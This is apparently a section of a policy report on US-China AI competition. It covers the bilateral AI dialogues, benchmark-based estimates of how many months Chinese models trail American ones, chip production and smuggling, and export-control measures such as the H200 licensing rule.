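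American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the Washington summit a few days later, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". The two sides also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

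Bessent wanted the incident channel to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but as of mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new measures covered Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, as Anthropic had asked. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump,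 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Evidence on the effect of a lead

The two countries have kept talking despite chip controls. The Geneva meeting took place after two rounds of controls, and the Shenzhen agreement came within days of another. But the controls seem to affect what the talks are about. Beijing used part of the Geneva meeting to complain about them, and scholars at Fudan University expected export controls to feature in the new dialogue because trade negotiators were coordinating it.

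The agreements so far are a poor test of Anthropic's claim, because neither side had to give up much. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that in 2024 each country wanted human control of nuclear weapons for its own reasons, whether or not the other agreed. They want the new dialogue to be a regular exchange of testing methods and safety techniques, also without concessions from either side. A lead would matter less in such talks. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren similarly conclude from a US-China agreement on military safety at sea that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

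Anthropic's claim also assumes that a country with a lead would accept limits on itself. The Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules while American models were ahead, and Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. Another administration might behave differently.

A better test would be an agreement that required China to give something up, such as a promise not to release the weights of any model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. It would support Anthropic's view if China became more willing to make such a promise as the American lead grew, and its critics' view if China demanded chips first or stopped using the incident channel after new controls. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the lead from the effects of the two presidents' relationship and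 the simultaneous negotiations over tariffs and rare earths.

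## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Anthropic says in the 2028 paper that American models are "at least several months" ahead. Other estimates published in 2026 range from a few weeks to eleven months. They differ partly because Chinese labs released better models as the year went on, but much of the difference comes from how the gap was measured.

### How test scores become months

The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. It gives American and Chinese models the same benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. A plain average of the scores would mislead, because some tasks are much harder than others, so CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

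p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave equal weight to five fields: cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

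CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. If V4 Pro solves 50% of tasks of a certain kind, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of them, and if V4 Pro solves 10%, GPT-5.5 should solve about 58%.

CAISI then plots the best American models by release date and fits a trend line through their scores. The lead is the time from when that line passed the Chinese model's score to when the Chinese model was released.

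Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, illustrate this last step. Its Epoch Capabilities Index also uses item response theory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on the index. The best American model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0. Epoch AI found that the best scores had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.17 points a month, so the gap of 9.4 points was equivalent to about eight months. This matches the time between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored 144.6 eight months earlier, at the end of March 2025.

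This estimate is imprecise. Epoch AI's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, and at 1.17 points a month, that range alone equals more than five months. Comparing many models is safer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. That made it roughly as able as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old. These are CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and two of the American models:

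| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
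| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests, but the mathematics tests could hardly separate the models because they all got nearly everything right. Most of the gap comes from three harder tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform at Arizona State University, PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning. CAISI weights the fields equally, so ARC-AGI-2 counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together.

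Outsiders cannot repeat all of CAISI's evaluation. CAISI built PortBench and has kept the tasks secret, and the ARC Prize Foundation shares its semi-private tasks with very few people. The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". In a forum thread about the evaluation, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter thought DeepSeek had probably tuned its model to public tests. The commenter added that a less charitable reading was that the US government had found American models best on tests that only it could run.

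Tuning to public tests is the more likely explanation, since a developer can't train a model on the answers to a secret test. CAISI also committed to its set of tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. It had found the same unevenness in November 2025, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one mathematics test but scored only 40% to GPT-5's 74% on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. Still, PortBench would be more convincing if someone outside the government could run it.

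The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's counterpart, estimated a smaller gap. It judged V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to be about level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV, and put the gap for most of 2025 at six to ten months. UK AISI's estimates therefore suggest the gap was narrowing, while CAISI's trend lines showed it widening.

CAISI's table also shows how much the American lead depends on one company. Opus 4.6 was closer to V4 Pro than to GPT-5.5. The eight-month lead is that of the leading American company, and the others may be much closer to their Chinese competitors.

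### Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, Moonshot said it was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable, according to Froman and McGuire. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted the results Moonshot published on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model then a week old, on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The analyst also noted that 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent and that none tested hacking.

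A week after the release, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their own results from two hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each known flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker wants. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference was clearest at the last stage, which K3 completed in none of the 41 tasks and the best American models completed in 20 on average.

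The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two most capable American models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven of ten.

The institutes called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so K3's place on their trend chart depends on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. They did not convert the result into a gap in months. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route to the goal, so even one success in ten is little evidence that an attack on a well-guarded company would succeed.

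They also switched off the safeguards on the American models but tested K3 as it was. That is a sensible way to compare what each country's developers have built, which is what matters for Anthropic's argument, but it doesn't show what customers get. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that American models refused to work on, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

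The gap on ExploitBench is directly relevant to Anthropic's fear that a Chinese lab could build a model like Mythos. A lab whose model cannot yet turn a known browser flaw into full control of the browser is still some way from doing so. But K3 got further on the benchmark than any earlier open-weight model.

### Estimates that the gap had nearly closed

Many people concluded from the Chinese model K3 that China no longer trailed far behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It cited Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In the general text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40% less. Arena ranked K3 first in six of seven categories,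 according to the Washington Examiner's *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift — it's a Trojan horse*.

Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, ranked K3 third in the world in July. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by the middle of September K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Rankings like this favor whichever country has released new models most recently.

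Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%.

Some people considered the two countries' models nearly level before K3 existed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published in April, concluded that the distance between their top models "has closed almost completely". In March, the best American model led the best Chinese one on Arena by only 2.7%, with 1,503 points to 1,464, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026). A few weeks later, CAISI reported a gap of eight months.

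These percentages make the gaps look smaller than they are. Arena's points work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players is meaningful. A difference of 39 points means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is a modest advantage, but expressing those points as a percentage of 1,464 is meaningless. Percentages are also misleading on Epoch's index, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 6% lower than Gemini 3 Pro but was eight months behind. A 6% gap on Bloomberg's measure could also correspond to a lead of several months.

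K3 left experts in Washington unsure what to believe about the American lead, which had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post. The article also covered a new model from Alibaba, which owns the newspaper. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the newspaper, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, Fedasiuk argued that the rivalry was becoming a worldwide contest over infrastructure. He thought the export controls had slowed the expansion of China's AI but had not stopped its development. If he is right, the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones may become a less useful guide to which country is ahead.

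### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gap depend most on the choice of tasks. Using the same method, scaling01 found that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 was very good at these useful skills, which labs can measure and practise. Epoch's index gives more credit for hard tasks that few models can do. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder suggested that K3 might be weak at hacking because it had learned from Claude's answers, which rarely cover that subject.

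The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. One method uses the American models that scored just above and just below the Chinese one, while another, used by CAISI, compares trend lines. For K3, comparing trend lines gives a lag of 6.1 months on Epoch's index, slightly more than the nearest-model method gives, and 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index, about twice the nearest-model estimate. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never catch up on Epoch's.

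A gap in points does not always convert neatly into months. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months. The two measures probably differ because progress comes in jumps. Just after a big American release, a Chinese model can be many points behind a rival that is only weeks old.

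All of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. They leave out how much better the best American model has become since. If Anthropic had finished a vastly better model the day before K3 came out, K3 would still have been the same number of months behind. Including that progress requires estimating how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 did this for Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement on 7 April. Extending the Chinese trend line gave March 2027, a gap of 11 months, with a range of about nine to 14. Moonshot and Zhipu had been improving faster than the Chinese average, and their own trends gave a little under nine months.

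Most measurements cover only models that the public can use. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. American labs may have been holding back other models because they were worried about hacking or unsure about the law, and scaling01 thinks this explains much of China's apparent progress in July. That is plausible, but Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't compare the two countries' unreleased models.

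Taking cost into account can reverse the result. When CAISI looked for an American model similar to V4 Pro in price and ability, only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A company with a fixed budget might therefore reasonably see no American lead, even though an army that wants the best model at any price would see a large one.

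A model's score also depends on how much effort the tester puts in. CAISI limited how much text each model could process per task, and it says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and budgets. It used the same limits and supporting software for every model, which makes the comparison fair but does not show what each could do with a specialist team's help. scaling01 suspects that quick, low-budget tests understate American models' ability more than Chinese models', but no published test has confirmed this or ruled it out.

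### The position at the end of 2026

Most estimates given in months that autumn put the American lead at between four and nine. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told a Harvard audience in early October that the United States was about six months ahead, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 12 November the writer Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution. Chhabra had given the same range for Anthropic in July. These estimates may not be independent, since people who quote a lead in months have often read the same few measurements.

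On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind American ones because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be only slightly more than the gap CAISI measured in May.

The evidence best fits a lead of about five to nine months for American models in general ability. The lead is probably longer in hacking and shorter in everyday programming. Anthropic's May description of the lead as "at least several months" is still fair.

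Anthropic wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. At the recent rate of progress, that lead would equal 14 to 28 points on Epoch's index. About 24 points separate the original GPT-4 of March 2023 from GPT-5, so a two-year lead would put the best Chinese model further behind than GPT-4 was behind GPT-5. If progress speeds up, each month of lead will equal more points. Epoch found a gap of 14 months at one point after 2023, near the lower end of Anthropic's range, but the average over those years was only seven.

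A lead measured while both countries are moving fast may also be a poor guide to what would happen if one of them slowed down. On 1 December, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguished what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, for example by distilling its models. If much of their progress comes from American models, it would slow when American progress slowed, and the United States could pause for longer than its lead in months suggests. But if Chinese labs make most of their progress on their own, a six-month pause could use up the whole lead. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that Washington would need to secure similar restraint from Beijing before slowing down.

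In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030, so the lead is the time China takes to catch up with a given American model. Mythos Preview offers an early test. If Moonshot's trend holds, a Chinese model will reach the same level in late December 2026, giving a lead of less than nine months. If no Chinese model does so before 7 April 2027, the lead will have been at least a year, the minimum Anthropic wants. Most of the measures Anthropic proposes could not have had much effect by then.

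## Whether access to chips decides the outcome

Anthropic wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Most measurements put the current lead at five to nine months, and Anthropic expects chip controls to supply much of the difference. In the paper, it cites projections that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightens its controls.

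### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

The Huawei figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations fellow who also wants a longer American lead. He multiplied the number of AI chips Huawei and Nvidia would each make by the chips' total processing performance, which measures how many calculations a chip can do per second. He took the performance figures mainly from the companies' published plans and estimated the quantities. For 2026 he assumed 2 million chips from Huawei and 6.75 million from Nvidia. Huawei would then make about 30% as many chips as Nvidia, each about a seventh as powerful on average, which gives it 4% of Nvidia's total computing power.

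Anthropic quoted his generous case for Huawei, which assumed twice the production that the highest public estimates implied. His middle case put Huawei's output at under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027, which would have supported Anthropic's argument more strongly.

McGuire left out every chipmaker except Nvidia and Huawei. He estimated that Google's chips alone added about a third to Nvidia's total in 2025, while Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, would add about 12% to Huawei's if it met its sales target. He also relied on advertised performance, though DeepSeek's researchers had found that Huawei's 910C chip achieved only 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 in practice. Correcting for either would make the American advantage larger.

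Newer production estimates support the 4%. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. It estimates that Huawei's chips will do the work of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's the work of 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the margin of error. In his June testimony to the Senate, Feith cited a lower estimate of 1 to 2%, which compares Huawei with all American production.

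These percentages make it clear that China could not soon replace American chips with its own. But they are a poor guide to how much compute Chinese labs have, because the labs also use chips that they import, smuggle or rent.

### What limits Chinese production

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with memory that feeds them data. Export controls make both hard for China to produce.

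SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies, has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and has to use the older deep ultraviolet kind. It can still make very fine circuits by printing a single layer in several passes, but each extra pass slows production, raises the cost and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that Nvidia's supplier TSMC will use for its next chips. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China apparently has a prototype.

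Anthropic also wants to restrict servicing of the deep ultraviolet machines that China already owns. A ban on new sales leaves those machines running, but they need spare parts and maintenance, so a ban on servicing could reduce what existing factories produce. The United States would need the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree.

For now, the older machines limit the quality of Huawei's chips more than the quantity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026. Under its baseline forecast, Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of those.

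Memory is the tighter limit on China's chip supply. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei this year, but only about 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 would use a slower type of memory, and the rest would depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

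CXMT, China's main memory maker, is forecast to expand its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. This would reduce Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold to 11-fold. But Nvidia's chips would by then do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from about three times now, so Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia if it relied on Chinese memory. Epoch AI also considered an implausible case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei would then produce 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

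*Escape Velocity*, by the analyst firm Futurum, puts Chinese memory one generation behind, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. Even if Futurum is right, China would still have to make far more memory.

Huawei's long-term answer is to stack logic dies on top of one another, which fits more transistors into a chip without having to print them smaller. The export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. The first Huawei AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to do the same with much denser dies.

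### How Chinese labs get American chips

The most detailed count of China's compute is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026. It adds up every source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used over the internet | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
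| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement gives the count some support, but the count's author is least confident in the figure for chips used abroad, which are the largest source.

In the biggest known chip-smuggling case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. When the case became public, ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody knows the true figure very well if a single prosecution can raise the estimate by 30%. Epoch AI instead added up specific allegations, which came to almost 300,000 by the end of 2025. Most of those are unproven, and the total leaves out shipments that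 nobody noticed.

Huawei has also got round the controls by hiding that it was the customer. TSMC made nearly 3 million logic dies for it in 2023 and 2024, apparently with Sophgo as the front. In June 2026, ChinaTalk described the gap in the rules on such contract manufacturing as "still wide open".

Unlike smuggling, using chips abroad was generally legal. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not buy for use in China. Anthropic groups this with smuggling as "illicit and evasive compute access", though it acknowledges the gap in the law.

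The Commerce Department could have acted earlier on remote access to chips. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains, it can attach conditions to the licence when an American company exports chips to a foreign data centre, but it had not used this power to limit remote access. It has much less power over data centres inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The measures of 16 November 2026 covered Chinese companies' use of data centres overseas. By ChinaTalk's count, chips used remotely made up more than a third of the compute available to China, so restricting their use may matter more than any crackdown on smugglers.

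ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese labs could use the remote chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a distance. One of its readers disagreed, and the reader's view fits the Financial Times report better. Most of the data in a training run moves between chips in the same building, so the engineers can work from anywhere.

### What an 11-fold advantage is worth in months

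Anthropic attributes the 11-fold figure to "one study" and describes it as the result of tighter controls. But Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put the current ratio of American to Chinese compute at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. They define a country's compute as its stock of AI chips, weighted by each chip's effectiveness. If they are right, tighter controls would roughly preserve the existing advantage, which has so far produced a lead of well under a year.

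Ratios like these depend on what the analyst counts. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) gives the United States 44% of the world's data-centre computing capacity and China about a quarter, an advantage of less than two to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one, though the American chips are better. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times, but it covers only chips made in 2026 and assumes no exports or smuggling.

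ChinaTalk's count helps explain where a figure near 11 might come from. In that count, China has 2.8 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If American companies had all the rest, their advantage would be about 6 to 1. Excluding the chips China uses remotely would raise it to 10 to 1, and excluding smuggled chips as well would raise it to 14 to 1. These ratios are a little too high because other countries have chips too.

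A ratio converts into months if one knows how fast compute is growing. Suppose the compute used to train the best models grows by a factor g each year. A country with one eleventh of the leader's compute then has what the leader had t years ago, where g^t = 11, so

t = ln 11 / ln g

At g = 4 this gives 21 months, and at g = 5 it gives 18. McGuire reports average growth of 4.2-fold a year since 2018, which gives 20 months. Using the growth of America's total compute instead, which CNAS puts at about threefold a year, gives 26 months. Most of these results are within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months, but all are at least twice the measured lead. By the same calculation, a lead of five to nine months corresponds to a compute advantage of only about two or three to one.

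The formula leaves out better training methods. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. If compute grows 4.2-fold and the same compute also goes four times as far, the leader's effective compute grows about 17-fold a year. A rival with old chips but up-to-date methods is therefore not very far behind:

| Chips available to China | American advantage | Lag if China's methods are as dated as its compute | Lag if its methods are current |
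|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 6 to 1 | 15 months | 8 months |
| No remote use | 10 to 1 | 19 months | 10 months |
| Anthropic's figure | 11 to 1 | 20 months | 10 months |
| No remote use or smuggling | 14 to 1 | 22 months | 11 months |

The measured lead of five to nine months fits the top of the last column best. The arithmetic is rough, especially because the fourfold figure is one person's estimate from almost two years ago. But it suggests that completely closing the hardware loopholes would add only three months to the lead if Chinese labs kept their methods current, and about seven if they didn't. The lead would clearly reach Anthropic's range only in the second case. The last row is also a limit that Washington could approach only slowly, because smuggled chips already in China will keep working for years.

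### Whether more compute produces better methods

Anthropic expects Chinese methods to fall behind because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. It calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it".

The evidence so far tends to count against the claim that access to chips decides the outcome. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A tenfold deficit would put a lab 19 months behind if its methods lagged as far as its compute. Yet UK AISI put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind closed models. DeepSeek's cheap models of 2024 and 2025 were also evidence against the claim.

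Chinese researchers may have learned many of the missing improvements from published papers and from people who had worked elsewhere, rather than inventing them with few chips. Some of their progress may also have come from distilling American models. Even if Anthropic is right that more compute leads to more discoveries, the resulting lead may not last, because discoveries spread. It would last longer if the laboratories kept their methods secret, or if AI systems that need enormous amounts of compute took over most of the research. Neither was fully true of the models the testers measured.

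The lead may also be shorter than the compute gap suggests because a country can put a larger share of its chips into training and leave its customers waiting. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that Zhipu had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier daily level when demand overwhelmed its servers, and that DeepSeek's service often slows down. American companies have far more paying users and spend much of their compute serving them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the main advantage of America's larger total compute would be wider use of AI. It also predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, which did not happen.

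Some of the effect of the export controls may be delayed. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on chips that it imported before Washington tightened the rules in 2023. Those chips are now old, and Chinese companies cannot legally replace them with chips as close to the American frontier as those once were. If the controls work with a delay, the American lead should grow in 2027 even without new measures. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects something like this, and its *Why America Wins* argues that "in the end, it all comes down to compute".

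### The H200 rule and the bills in Congress

Trump's approval of H200 sales to China came with conditions. A rule of 13 January 2026 lets the Commerce Department license sales case by case. For each type of chip, the number sold to China may not exceed half the number sold in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and because they enter the country for testing, the government can collect a 25% import tariff on them. This arrangement may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

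Sellers must also certify that the sales won't delay any American customer's order and that no Chinese military user will get access. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, thinks the Commerce Department could rarely prove a certification false. The most likely buyers include Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The rule keeps a presumption against sales to Chinese-owned data centres in other countries, but Chinese companies could rent from other owners there.

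CNAS calculates that the cap would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. McGuire estimates that a million H200s would increase the AI compute China installs that year by 250%. ITIF doubts that the sales matter that much, because it thinks China already has surplus computing capacity. That is hard to reconcile with Zhipu turning customers away, unless the spare capacity consists of chips that AI labs don't want.

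Beijing has prevented most of this. Its customs officers told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary", according to CNAS. Beijing published no ban, so it could relax the policy at any time. McGuire had interpreted its earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips, but Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H200 when Washington offered it.

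Some people in Washington would tie chip sales to the balance of compute. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the CCP, would allow sales only while American data centres had at least ten times as much AI compute as China's. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest eight or nine times. Under either rule, the government would have to decide whether to count remote use. By ChinaTalk's figures, the ratio is either 6 to 1 or 10 to 1, depending on that decision.

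The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, partly overlaps with the November measures, but a law would be harder for a later administration to undo. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay where the government has allowed them, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that could help. This verification would detect chips that had been moved, but not a forbidden customer logging in to a permitted data centre. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. As of August, the White House still opposed three of the bills before Congress.

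The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) said licensing H200 sales while Congress tried to restrict remote access sent "mixed signals" about what the United States wanted. The contradiction remained in November.

### Whether controls strengthen China's chip industry

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the chip controls will undermine their own purpose. In Futurum's account of his argument, denying China American chips can work only for a limited time, and the longer it continues, the faster China builds an industry that doesn't need them.

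Chinese chipmakers have grown. They supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 41%, while Nvidia's share fell to 55% from the 95% it says it had before the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, and analysts at Bernstein thought Nvidia's share could fall to about 8% in the coming years (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). But market share is a weak test of growth, because Huawei's share would rise if Nvidia stopped selling, even if Huawei made no more chips than before.

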